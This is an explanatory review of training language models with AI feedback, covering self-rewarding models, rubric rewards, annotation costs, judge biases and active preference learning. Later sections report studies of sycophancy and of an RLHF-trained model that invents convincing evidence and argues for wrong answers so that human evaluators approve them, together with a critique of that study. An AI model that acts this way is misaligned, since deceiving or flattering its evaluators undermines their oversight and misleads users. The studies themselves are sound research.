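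The control also doesn't test the effect of human labels. Testing that would require offline DPO on the old pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels, or online DPO with human annotators. Lee and colleagues found that replacing human labels with AI labels on the same old summaries made little difference, although they used reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues kept the labels the same and still found an advantage for on-policy training. Together, these results make it likely that fresh samples contributed to the 64% to 8% win, but they don't show how much.

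He and colleagues later found a smaller lead for online AI feedback. Online DPO had a 78% win rate on summarisation, 11 points higher than offline DPO.

### When the policy judges itself

A model can also annotate its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B both to write responses and to judge them, so that any improvement in judging would carry over to the next round of training. They began with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The best and worst responses became a preference pair for DPO.

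The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% before the first round of DPO, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it received no new examples of judging. Some of the increase in win rate may come from longer responses, because the average length more than doubled and these figures are not adjusted for it. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that it was learning to use its existing knowledge better.

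Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found one reason. As the policy improves, its worst response to a prompt improves too, and the two halves of each pair become alike. In their runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality within a pair shrank ninefold. A DPO update is proportional to

gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)

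If the two responses are nearly the same, their gradients are too, and the update is close to zero. Over four rounds, the win rate rose from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, with smaller gains after the second round.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast between preferred and rejected responses by taking most of the rejected ones from the initial model. They also trained a temporary copy of the policy one step ahead and used its responses as the preferred ones when they scored higher. Two rounds with both changes reached 29.4%. Four rounds with only the old rejected responses took a similar amount of computation and reached 29.1%, so most of the benefit came from those responses. An old response can therefore be useful if it keeps the two responses in a pair different, although fresh samples are generally better.

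The quality of the judge is another limit. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with an outside judge of 6 billion parameters, results stayed about the same, but a 13-billion-parameter judge clearly improved them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and makes the policy more likely to exploit the judge's errors. To keep the judge improving, Meta-Rewarding has the model grade its own judgements and trains it on those grades as well. This adds no outside information, so an error that the model makes in all its roles can persist.

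More rounds of training can also make a model worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B policy trained with a language model as judge fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. The experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the fall.

### Rubrics as rewards

A single score for "quality" leaves the annotator to decide what quality means for each prompt. A rubric defines quality as a list of criteria. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a more recent use of AI judging, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check.

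Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a version at Scale AI for medical and scientific questions. A strong language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model checked every new response against the list. The reward was

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

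The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. For example, the criteria for a medical question might be, in the same order, to name the likely diagnosis, recommend a confirming test, explain the mechanism and avoid suggesting a dangerous dose. A response that does everything except recommend the test earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

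Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as judge. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, this produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria used for every prompt.

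In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Rubrics based on reference answers reached 35.9%, about level with the 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the judge more information about a good answer, and a rubric is one way to do that. The smaller improvement on the multiple-choice test is more independent evidence, because HealthBench also grades responses by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

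Researchers have tried different ways of splitting rubric writing and scoring between models. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria per prompt, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the responses of an 8-billion-parameter policy. In *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, a frozen copy of the initial policy did the scoring. Question-specific criteria made up 70% of the reward, and seven general criteria made up the other 30%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored its own plans too unreliably, so a 4-billion-parameter model scored them instead.

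Rubrics can also make self-judging more reliable if something outside the model tests them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy that wrote a rubric for each subtask and scored itself. It succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, compared with 73.1% when Kimi, a much stronger model, wrote and applied the rubrics. Training the policy to write rubrics that separated verified successes from verified failures raised its success rate to 74.8%, but rewarding rubrics only for spreading the scores apart made results worse. The trained policy's lead over the version judged by Kimi was less than two points, but it could correct its rubrics against verified outcomes, which ordinary self-rewarding lacks.

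Rubrics are useful even where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining program checks with rubric rewards has outperformed using either alone. Developers may need to revise the criteria during training as the policy learns to satisfy them.

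### The price of 256,000 AI judgements

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate used GPT-4's prices at the time and assumed an 830-token prompt, a 61-token rationale and two calls per pair. The human estimate used Google Cloud's charge of about $0.11 per 50 words read. At those rates, labeling the 256,000 comparisons that visibly changed Guo and colleagues' policy would cost about $15,000 with AI and $171,000 with people. The second figure happens to match the earlier wage estimate for the same job.

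Modern chat responses are often longer than Reddit summaries. If the instructions, the prompt and both responses come to 1,500 tokens, judging each pair in both orders takes

256,000 × 2 × 1,500 = 768 million input tokens

Each dollar charged per million input tokens therefore adds $768 to the bill. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses three round rates as well as GPT-4's 2023 price. The round rates assume that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The last two columns include the cost of a rationale written before each verdict.

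| Price per million tokens, input / output | Input only | With a 61-token rationale | With 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.50 | $77 | $92 | $333 |
| $1 / $5 | $768 | $924 | $3,328 |
| $5 / $25 | $3,840 | $4,621 | $16,640 |
| $30 / $60 (GPT-4 in 2023) | $23,040 | $24,914 | $53,760 |

Even the most expensive case costs less than a third of the human annotators' wages. Long reasoning can cost more than processing all the text the judge reads, so it needs to improve the judgements enough to justify the expense. Rubrics also multiply the cost if the judge checks each criterion in a separate call.

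The saving in time is larger. Each training step needs 256 calls to judge 128 pairs in both orders, and these can run in parallel. If each batch takes 5 seconds, judging adds just under 3 hours over 2,000 steps. At 30 seconds a batch, it adds about 17 hours. Forty people would need more than five weeks for the same steps. The speed depends on having enough computing capacity to judge a whole batch at once, because running the calls one at a time, at a second each, would take six days.

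Checking the AI annotator against people adds a cost that does not fall with token prices. If three people each judge the same 2,000 pairs, at two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour, the check takes 200 hours and costs $4,000, which is more than the AI annotator costs in many of the cases above. If the annotator agrees with their majority choice about 75% of the time, the margin of error on that rate is about 2 percentage points. A developer would need to repeat the check after changing the annotator's instructions, or once the policy's outputs change substantially.

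Labels that differ by only 2 points in their agreement with people can produce meaningfully different policies. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies using the same annotator with different prompts. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time for the first policy and 78.0% for the second, and human evaluators preferred the second policy in 59% of comparisons. Yet the reward models trained on those labels ranked the other way, with 77.9% accuracy for the first and 74.2% for the second. Agreement on a test set is therefore useful for screening out bad annotators but unreliable for choosing between good ones. Having people compare the finished policies is more dependable, though Lee and colleagues' evaluations took about 18,000 human ratings.

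## Errors of AI annotators and human annotators

The kind of mistake an annotator makes matters more for training than the number of mistakes. Random errors, such as misclicks, favour no particular kind of response, so they largely cancel out over many labels. Systematic errors recur whenever a response has some feature, such as extra length, so a reward model learns to reward that feature.

### Random and systematic errors

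Suppose two annotators each judge 1,000 pairs of responses. In every pair one response is better, and in half of the pairs the better response is also longer. The first annotator flips 25% of the labels at random. The second picks the longer response on a random 10% of pairs, regardless of quality, and judges the rest correctly.

| | Random flips | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 750 | 950 |
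| Labels favouring the longer response | 500 | 550 |
| Chance of picking the longer of two equally good responses | 50% | 55% |
| Reward gap between those two responses | 0 | 0.2 |

The length-biased annotator makes only a fifth as many mistakes, but all 50 of them favour the longer response. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, even a reward gap of 0.2 makes the optimal policy multiply the odds of the longer response by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. A policy that wrote the longer response half the time would write it 88% of the time. Collecting 100,000 labels would not help, because the reward model would only estimate the 0.2 gap more precisely.

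Random flips also limit the reward gap to at most 1.1, because the better response wins 75% of the time however much better it is. But the gap has the right sign, and at the same β it still multiplies the odds of the better response by about 59,000. The biased annotator remains the better choice when responses clearly differ in quality, but its bias determines the preference when they are about equally good, which happens more often as the policy improves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process mathematically for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It shows how a bias in preference data skews the reward, and how the skewed reward changes the model's behaviour.

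Real reward models tolerate random errors less well than the example suggests. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped varying shares of the labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained reward models on the results. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little, falling by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were flipped.

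Errors also did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the flips were on the clearest pairs. Annotators err most on close pairs, so their mistakes probably resemble the more harmful case. Noise can also create a bias. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information about quality, the reward model scored responses partly by length.

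### How often AI annotators agree with people

Agreement depends heavily on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. The table shows seven of them. MT-Bench records experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and its figures exclude pairs that people called ties. JudgeBench uses labels of objective correctness for problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Order bias is how far the first response's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

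| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench (%) | Agreement on JudgeBench (%) | Order bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 80.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 19.2 |

The judges score nearly the same on chat preferences, where an old model looks as good as a new one, but they differ by more than 30 points on correctness. A developer who picked an annotator by its MT-Bench score could therefore end up with one that performs close to chance on hard problems. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI judges agree with domain experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that require expert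 knowledge.

Raw agreement also includes lucky guesses. Cohen's kappa removes them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance does not fully explain such low values, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would still give a kappa of 0.70. The judges probably do much worse on ties, which the raw 85% figure omits.

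People can audit an AI annotator by relabelling a sample of its pairs, but an overall agreement rate hides systematic errors. An audit of the length-biased annotator in the example above would find 95% accuracy. Splitting the sample by length would show 100% accuracy when the better response was longer and 90% when it was shorter. Reading individual examples also helps. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of GPT-4's ratings, was found only by manual inspection, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

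### Order, length and self-preference

Zarei and colleagues had four open-weight models summarise 200 recent Guardian science articles, then had four AI judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Long responses can be just as difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset after a swap.

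Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal order bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, yet had the strongest order bias of all the judges.

Order bias is nevertheless one of the easier errors to handle in online training. Both responses usually come from the same policy, so neither position systematically holds the better one, and the bias acts as random noise. It becomes systematic if one position always holds a particular kind of response, such as a teacher model's answer. Shuffling the order prevents this without extra calls. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts also removes the noise, but it takes more calls. A judge that flips on 53% of pairs needs about 4.3 calls per usable label, and one that flips on 24% needs about 2.6.

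Reasoning before the verdict helps more if the judge can also declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues had judges assess each criterion in turn, reflect, and then choose a winner or "Equal". Together, the two changes cut disagreement between verdicts on reordered answers by 44% to 65% for every judge and prompt layout. The judges became more consistent, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. Ties also give DPO nothing to learn from. An earlier paper, *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), had the judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference when criticising the candidates. This let a 13-billion-parameter model give useful feedback from a principle as general as "best for humanity", although a judge that cannot answer the question has a poor reference.

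Shuffling the order of responses cannot remove a preference for length, because a response is just as long in either position. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries until a word counter showed they were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's share fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can hold more information.

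Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the 21 judges they tested. The correlation between verdicts and differences in length was below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so this difference does not show that newer judges are free of the bias. Developers would have to measure it on their own task. Matching the lengths of the two responses is a better remedy than subtracting a length penalty from the score, because the penalty can also lower the scores of answers that need to be long.

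Preference for a judge's own outputs is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two possibilities by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones:

bias = (share of pairs it loses × rate of choosing itself when it loses) − (share it wins × rate of rejecting itself when it wins)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 90% of those pairs, but also in 30% of the pairs it should lose. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percentage points. This small total doesn't show the 30% rate of unearned wins, so the paper recommends measuring that rate directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a similar approach with scores, subtracting a trusted reference score from the score the judge gives its own answer.

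In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken this bias, and disclosing which model wrote each answer changed it by only about 8%. Judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as a familiar style.

In online training, a judge may reward the policy for sounding like the judge, and a developer who uses the same judge for the final evaluation may mistake this for progress. This is more likely than the judge favouring its own answers, since it rarely compares them with another model's. Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of a related problem called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data generated by itself or a related model. The leakage score averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the result, and 3%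 to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

Using several judges reduces these errors only if the judges make different ones. Three judges that are each right 75% of the time reach 84% accuracy by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 75% if they all make the same errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to themselves, even when judging responses they did not write. A panel of models from several developers should therefore be more useful than several versions of one model.

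### When a strong annotator makes up for weak data

An AI annotator can also look more useful than it is if the policy was first trained on poor examples. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular recipes fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to judge its responses. The policy's improvement might come from GPT-4's greater ability, which it could have learned more simply by imitating GPT-4's answers.

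One experiment used several base models and a fixed set of prompts. In the standard version, each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's judgements for the other 90%. For most of the models, this raised win rates by more than 10 points compared with imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged pairs of answers, training on its judgements added little or nothing. The same was true when Claude did both.

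The result is surprising because GPT-4 was also the final evaluator and used the same instructions as in training, which should have favoured the policies trained on its judgements. A small simulation with 100 possible responses suggests an explanation. The student model mostly gave responses near the 40th percentile for quality, and the teacher gave ones near the 80th. Training on comparisons between the student's own responses improved the student, but it remained worse than the teacher because the best responses hardly ever appeared in the pairs.

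Sharma, Keh and colleagues collected all their pairs before DPO began, so their argument applies less to online training, where fresh samples reduce this coverage problem. The argument also assumes that a stronger model exists to imitate, which is not true for a developer training the strongest model available. It does not apply directly to human feedback, since most people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one.

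Later results support part of the argument. Much of the gain in Tsai and colleagues' experiments depended on GPT-4o's own answers, but keeping only the pairs in which those answers won also lowered the score by at least 6 points, so the judgements added something beyond imitation. Llama 2 70B's gains from judging itself also suggest this, though longer answers may explain some of them. None of these later experiments fine-tuned the same model on the annotator's own answers to the same prompts, which would be the decisive comparison. Without it, part of the gain from AI feedback may come from access to a better model.

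### Disagreement and haste among people

Human annotators disagree often enough that a perfect match with any one of them is an unrealistic target. Agreement in the projects described earlier ranged from about 63% to 77%. In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, but Wu also cites a finding that more than 30% of examples in preference data show divergent preferences with systematic causes. A majority vote removes the noise, but it overrules the minority when annotators want different things.

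Annotators' preferences also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* compared scoring each response with choosing the better response in a pair. The two methods gave inconsistent results for 60% of pairs, for both human and AI annotators.

People may not notice when software records the wrong choice. Wu asked participants to justify the response they had chosen, but sometimes showed them the other one. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

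AI judges failed a similar test in a different way. Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but some needed to reread their earlier reasoning to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see its earlier reasoning and 51.7% of the time when it could not. Judges changed their choices far more often when the choice was reported correctly but they were explicitly pressured to change it, at a median rate of 91% across 13 judges. An annotation prompt should therefore not hint at which answer the developer expects.

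Tired or rushed annotators tend to take shortcuts, which make their mistakes systematic rather than random. An annotator who skims tends to reward what is visible at a glance, such as confident wording or neat formatting. Shorter shifts and longer time limits should reduce this, but they raise the cost of each label.

### A taste for agreement

Human judgements can also reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as whether a response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about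 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and the possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeable reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeable reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. The reward model was trained on both human and AI judgements, so its preferences cannot be attributed to human judgements alone. The researchers therefore also asked five crowdworkers to compare each pair of replies. The workers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of their errors reflect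 ignorance rather than a preference for flattery.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored. Choosing the best of many responses by this adjusted score gave somewhat less sycophantic results than choosing by the original score. On the hardest misconceptions, choosing by the original score from 4,096 responses by a deliberately sycophantic model still gave a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

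Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than many accounts imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted agreement from agreement that leaves a false claim uncorrected. Their AI grader matched the majority label of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable response, and the gap when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

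| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable response chosen (%) | Less agreeable response chosen (%) | Gap (points) | Gap for invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

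In the remaining pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and rewarding agreement is reasonable in those cases. Chatbot Arena's figure of 23 points, which comes from people judging answers to their own questions, is the worrying one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims and rebalancing it before training. They did not train models on the three datasets, so the benefit of rebalancing is untested.

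### Wrong answers that persuade

Training on human approval might teach a model to hide its errors instead of correcting them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

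The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from general chat preferences and one from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

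| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | False approvals, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Human evaluators approved more of the trained model's answers than the original's, although accuracy hardly changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

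In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause of this result. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. Neither the language model nor the reward model could learn to prefer the truth, so persuasion was the main way to raise the score. The software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

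Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounted for most of the gain. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not hire new evaluators. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design as realistic, arguing that people with little time cannot check long articles either and that many developers shorten their inputs.

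The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but they no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. The more defensible conclusion is that a policy learns to persuade when its judge cannot check the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence in another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common in a marketplace test. Training on users' ratings also made a production model, GPT-4o, sycophantic in 2025.

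The corrected experiment suggests giving the judge the source material as a remedy. Tools also help if they test for the faults that matter. Wen and colleagues' students could run the programs but still missed faults that their own simple tests did not cover, whereas models trained on the full set of tests misled people far less. AI-written criticism can direct a person's attention to likely faults, and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports significant gains from it even on summaries that people could judge fairly easily. However, a critic that shares the policy's blind spots will miss the same errors. So will human auditors who work under the same time pressure as the original labellers, so a useful audit needs more time, better information or greater expertise than the original labelling.

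### Whose values the labels carry

Anyone can read an AI annotator's instructions, and a developer can change them in minutes. Human annotators have no equivalent document, because their judgements also reflect their backgrounds and their guesses about what their employer wants.

But instructions may reward behaviour their author didn't intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps under each of 20 such rubrics, and under 20 others that favoured the opposite of each value. Models trained under the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and those trained under the second 36.9%, compared with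 37.9% under neutral instructions.

The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, the gap nearly doubled between steps 500 and 1,000, so a longer run might have widened it further. A careful reader could have caught the problem in the social harmony rubric before training, which is the practical advantage of written criteria. But reading the rubric would not reveal the values that the judge model learned in its own training and applies wherever the criteria are vague.

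A single AI annotator also applies much the same outlook to every pair, so collecting more labels from it adds no new perspective. A pool of human annotators can supply that variety, but only if the developer recruits for it and does not rely on a few prolific workers, as an early Anthropic project did. Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, shows a near-zero preference for agreement. This suggests that recruitment and instructions can change what a model learns, although the prompts also differed between datasets. Even a varied pool loses its variety when a reward model reduces everyone's choices to one score. Recording which group made each choice would at least let the developer see where the groups disagree before averaging their choices.

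## Choosing which comparisons people should judge

A reward model learns little from a human judgement it could already have predicted. Yet many training loops show annotators whichever two responses the policy generates. The policy can easily generate more, so a developer can pick the most informative pair for a person to judge. Researchers call this active preference learning.

### Disagreement between plausible reward models

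More than one reward model fits any limited set of judgements, and models that agree on the pairs already judged can differ on new ones. Suppose a developer considers four such models equally plausible and can ask an annotator to judge one of two pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins, according to each model | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
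| Weight of each model after the annotator picks A | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% |
| Average information in the answer | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Bayes' rule gives the new weights by multiplying each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the annotator's choice, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. An answer about Pair 2 nearly rules out two of the models. The developer learns nothing about which model is right from an answer about Pair 1, because it changes every weight by the same factor and rescaling restores the old weights.

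A pair can also be unpredictable without being informative. If all four models gave each response a 50% chance of being chosen, the annotator's choice wouldn't favour one model over another. This uncertainty comes from annotators who are split or indifferent, so more labels can't remove it. The models disagree about Pair 2 because they have too little data, which more labels would fix. A single reward model that predicts 50% can't show which kind of uncertainty is responsible, so methods that rely on disagreement need several models.

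### Four algorithms with the same simulated annotator

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a training loop around this idea. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and feedback arrived in batches of 64 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They tested four algorithms:

1. Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons from the initial policy's responses, fitted a reward model, and then trained the policy.
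2. Periodic RLHF collected 400 batches at a time, or 25,600 comparisons, from the latest policy. After each round it retrained both models from their starting weights on all the data so far.
3. Online RLHF adjusted the reward model and the policy after every batch.
4. Information-directed exploration worked like online RLHF but also chose which two responses the annotator would compare.

The last two algorithms sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Online RLHF sent two of them, chosen at random, to the annotator. Information-directed exploration chose from all 120 possible pairs and sent the one whose predicted win probability varied most across 100 versions of the reward model.

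Training 100 full-sized reward models would be impractical, so the versions shared one large network and differed only in small output networks, called heads, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head combined a fixed random network with another that learned from the labels. Where labels exist, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one. Elsewhere, the random networks make the heads' predictions differ, so disagreement between heads indicates gaps in the data.

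Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every comparison, because a comparison depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Measuring the variance of win probabilities, rather than of rewards, avoids this problem.

One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a person's choice between them would have shown only a preference in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

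### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, a pattern that Asghari and colleagues call tanking. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave a weaker policy. Their remedy was a small change to the policy update, which originally multiplied the gradient of log π(response) by

P(response beats the other one) − 1/2

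The algorithm applies this to both responses in a pair. If the reward model gives the better response a 70% chance of winning, the multipliers are +0.2 and −0.2. The affirmative nudge adds a small positive number ε to both. If ε is 0.05, for example, the multipliers become +0.25 and −0.15, so the upward push is stronger than the downward one.

With the nudge, online training no longer collapsed, and the learning rate could stay high. The paper shows this effect but does not explain it. One plausible reason is that equal and opposite pushes can make both responses less likely, as often happens in DPO, and the lost probability may go to text that nobody has judged. The KL penalty's reference was a running average of the policy's own recent weights, so the penalty did not tie the policy to its starting point.

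### A tenfold saving in labels

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, that would reduce wages from about $133,000 to $13,000. The saving comes from the whole algorithm, including continuous updating and the nudge. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the pairs improved it further. The more elaborate heads alone can't explain that last gain, because the other algorithms did no better with a similar head.

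Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. This improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm, probably because a reward model lets the policy train on more pairs per human label. For every 64 human choices, the policy trained on up to 256 pairs: the 64 that the annotator had judged, 64 more from the same prompts, and 128 from prompts the annotator never saw. The reward model ranked the responses in the unjudged pairs. Online DPO with direct judgements can train on only the 64 judged pairs. This limit matters less when an AI annotator can label as many pairs as the developer wants, which may be why online DPO looked stronger in experiments with AI feedback.

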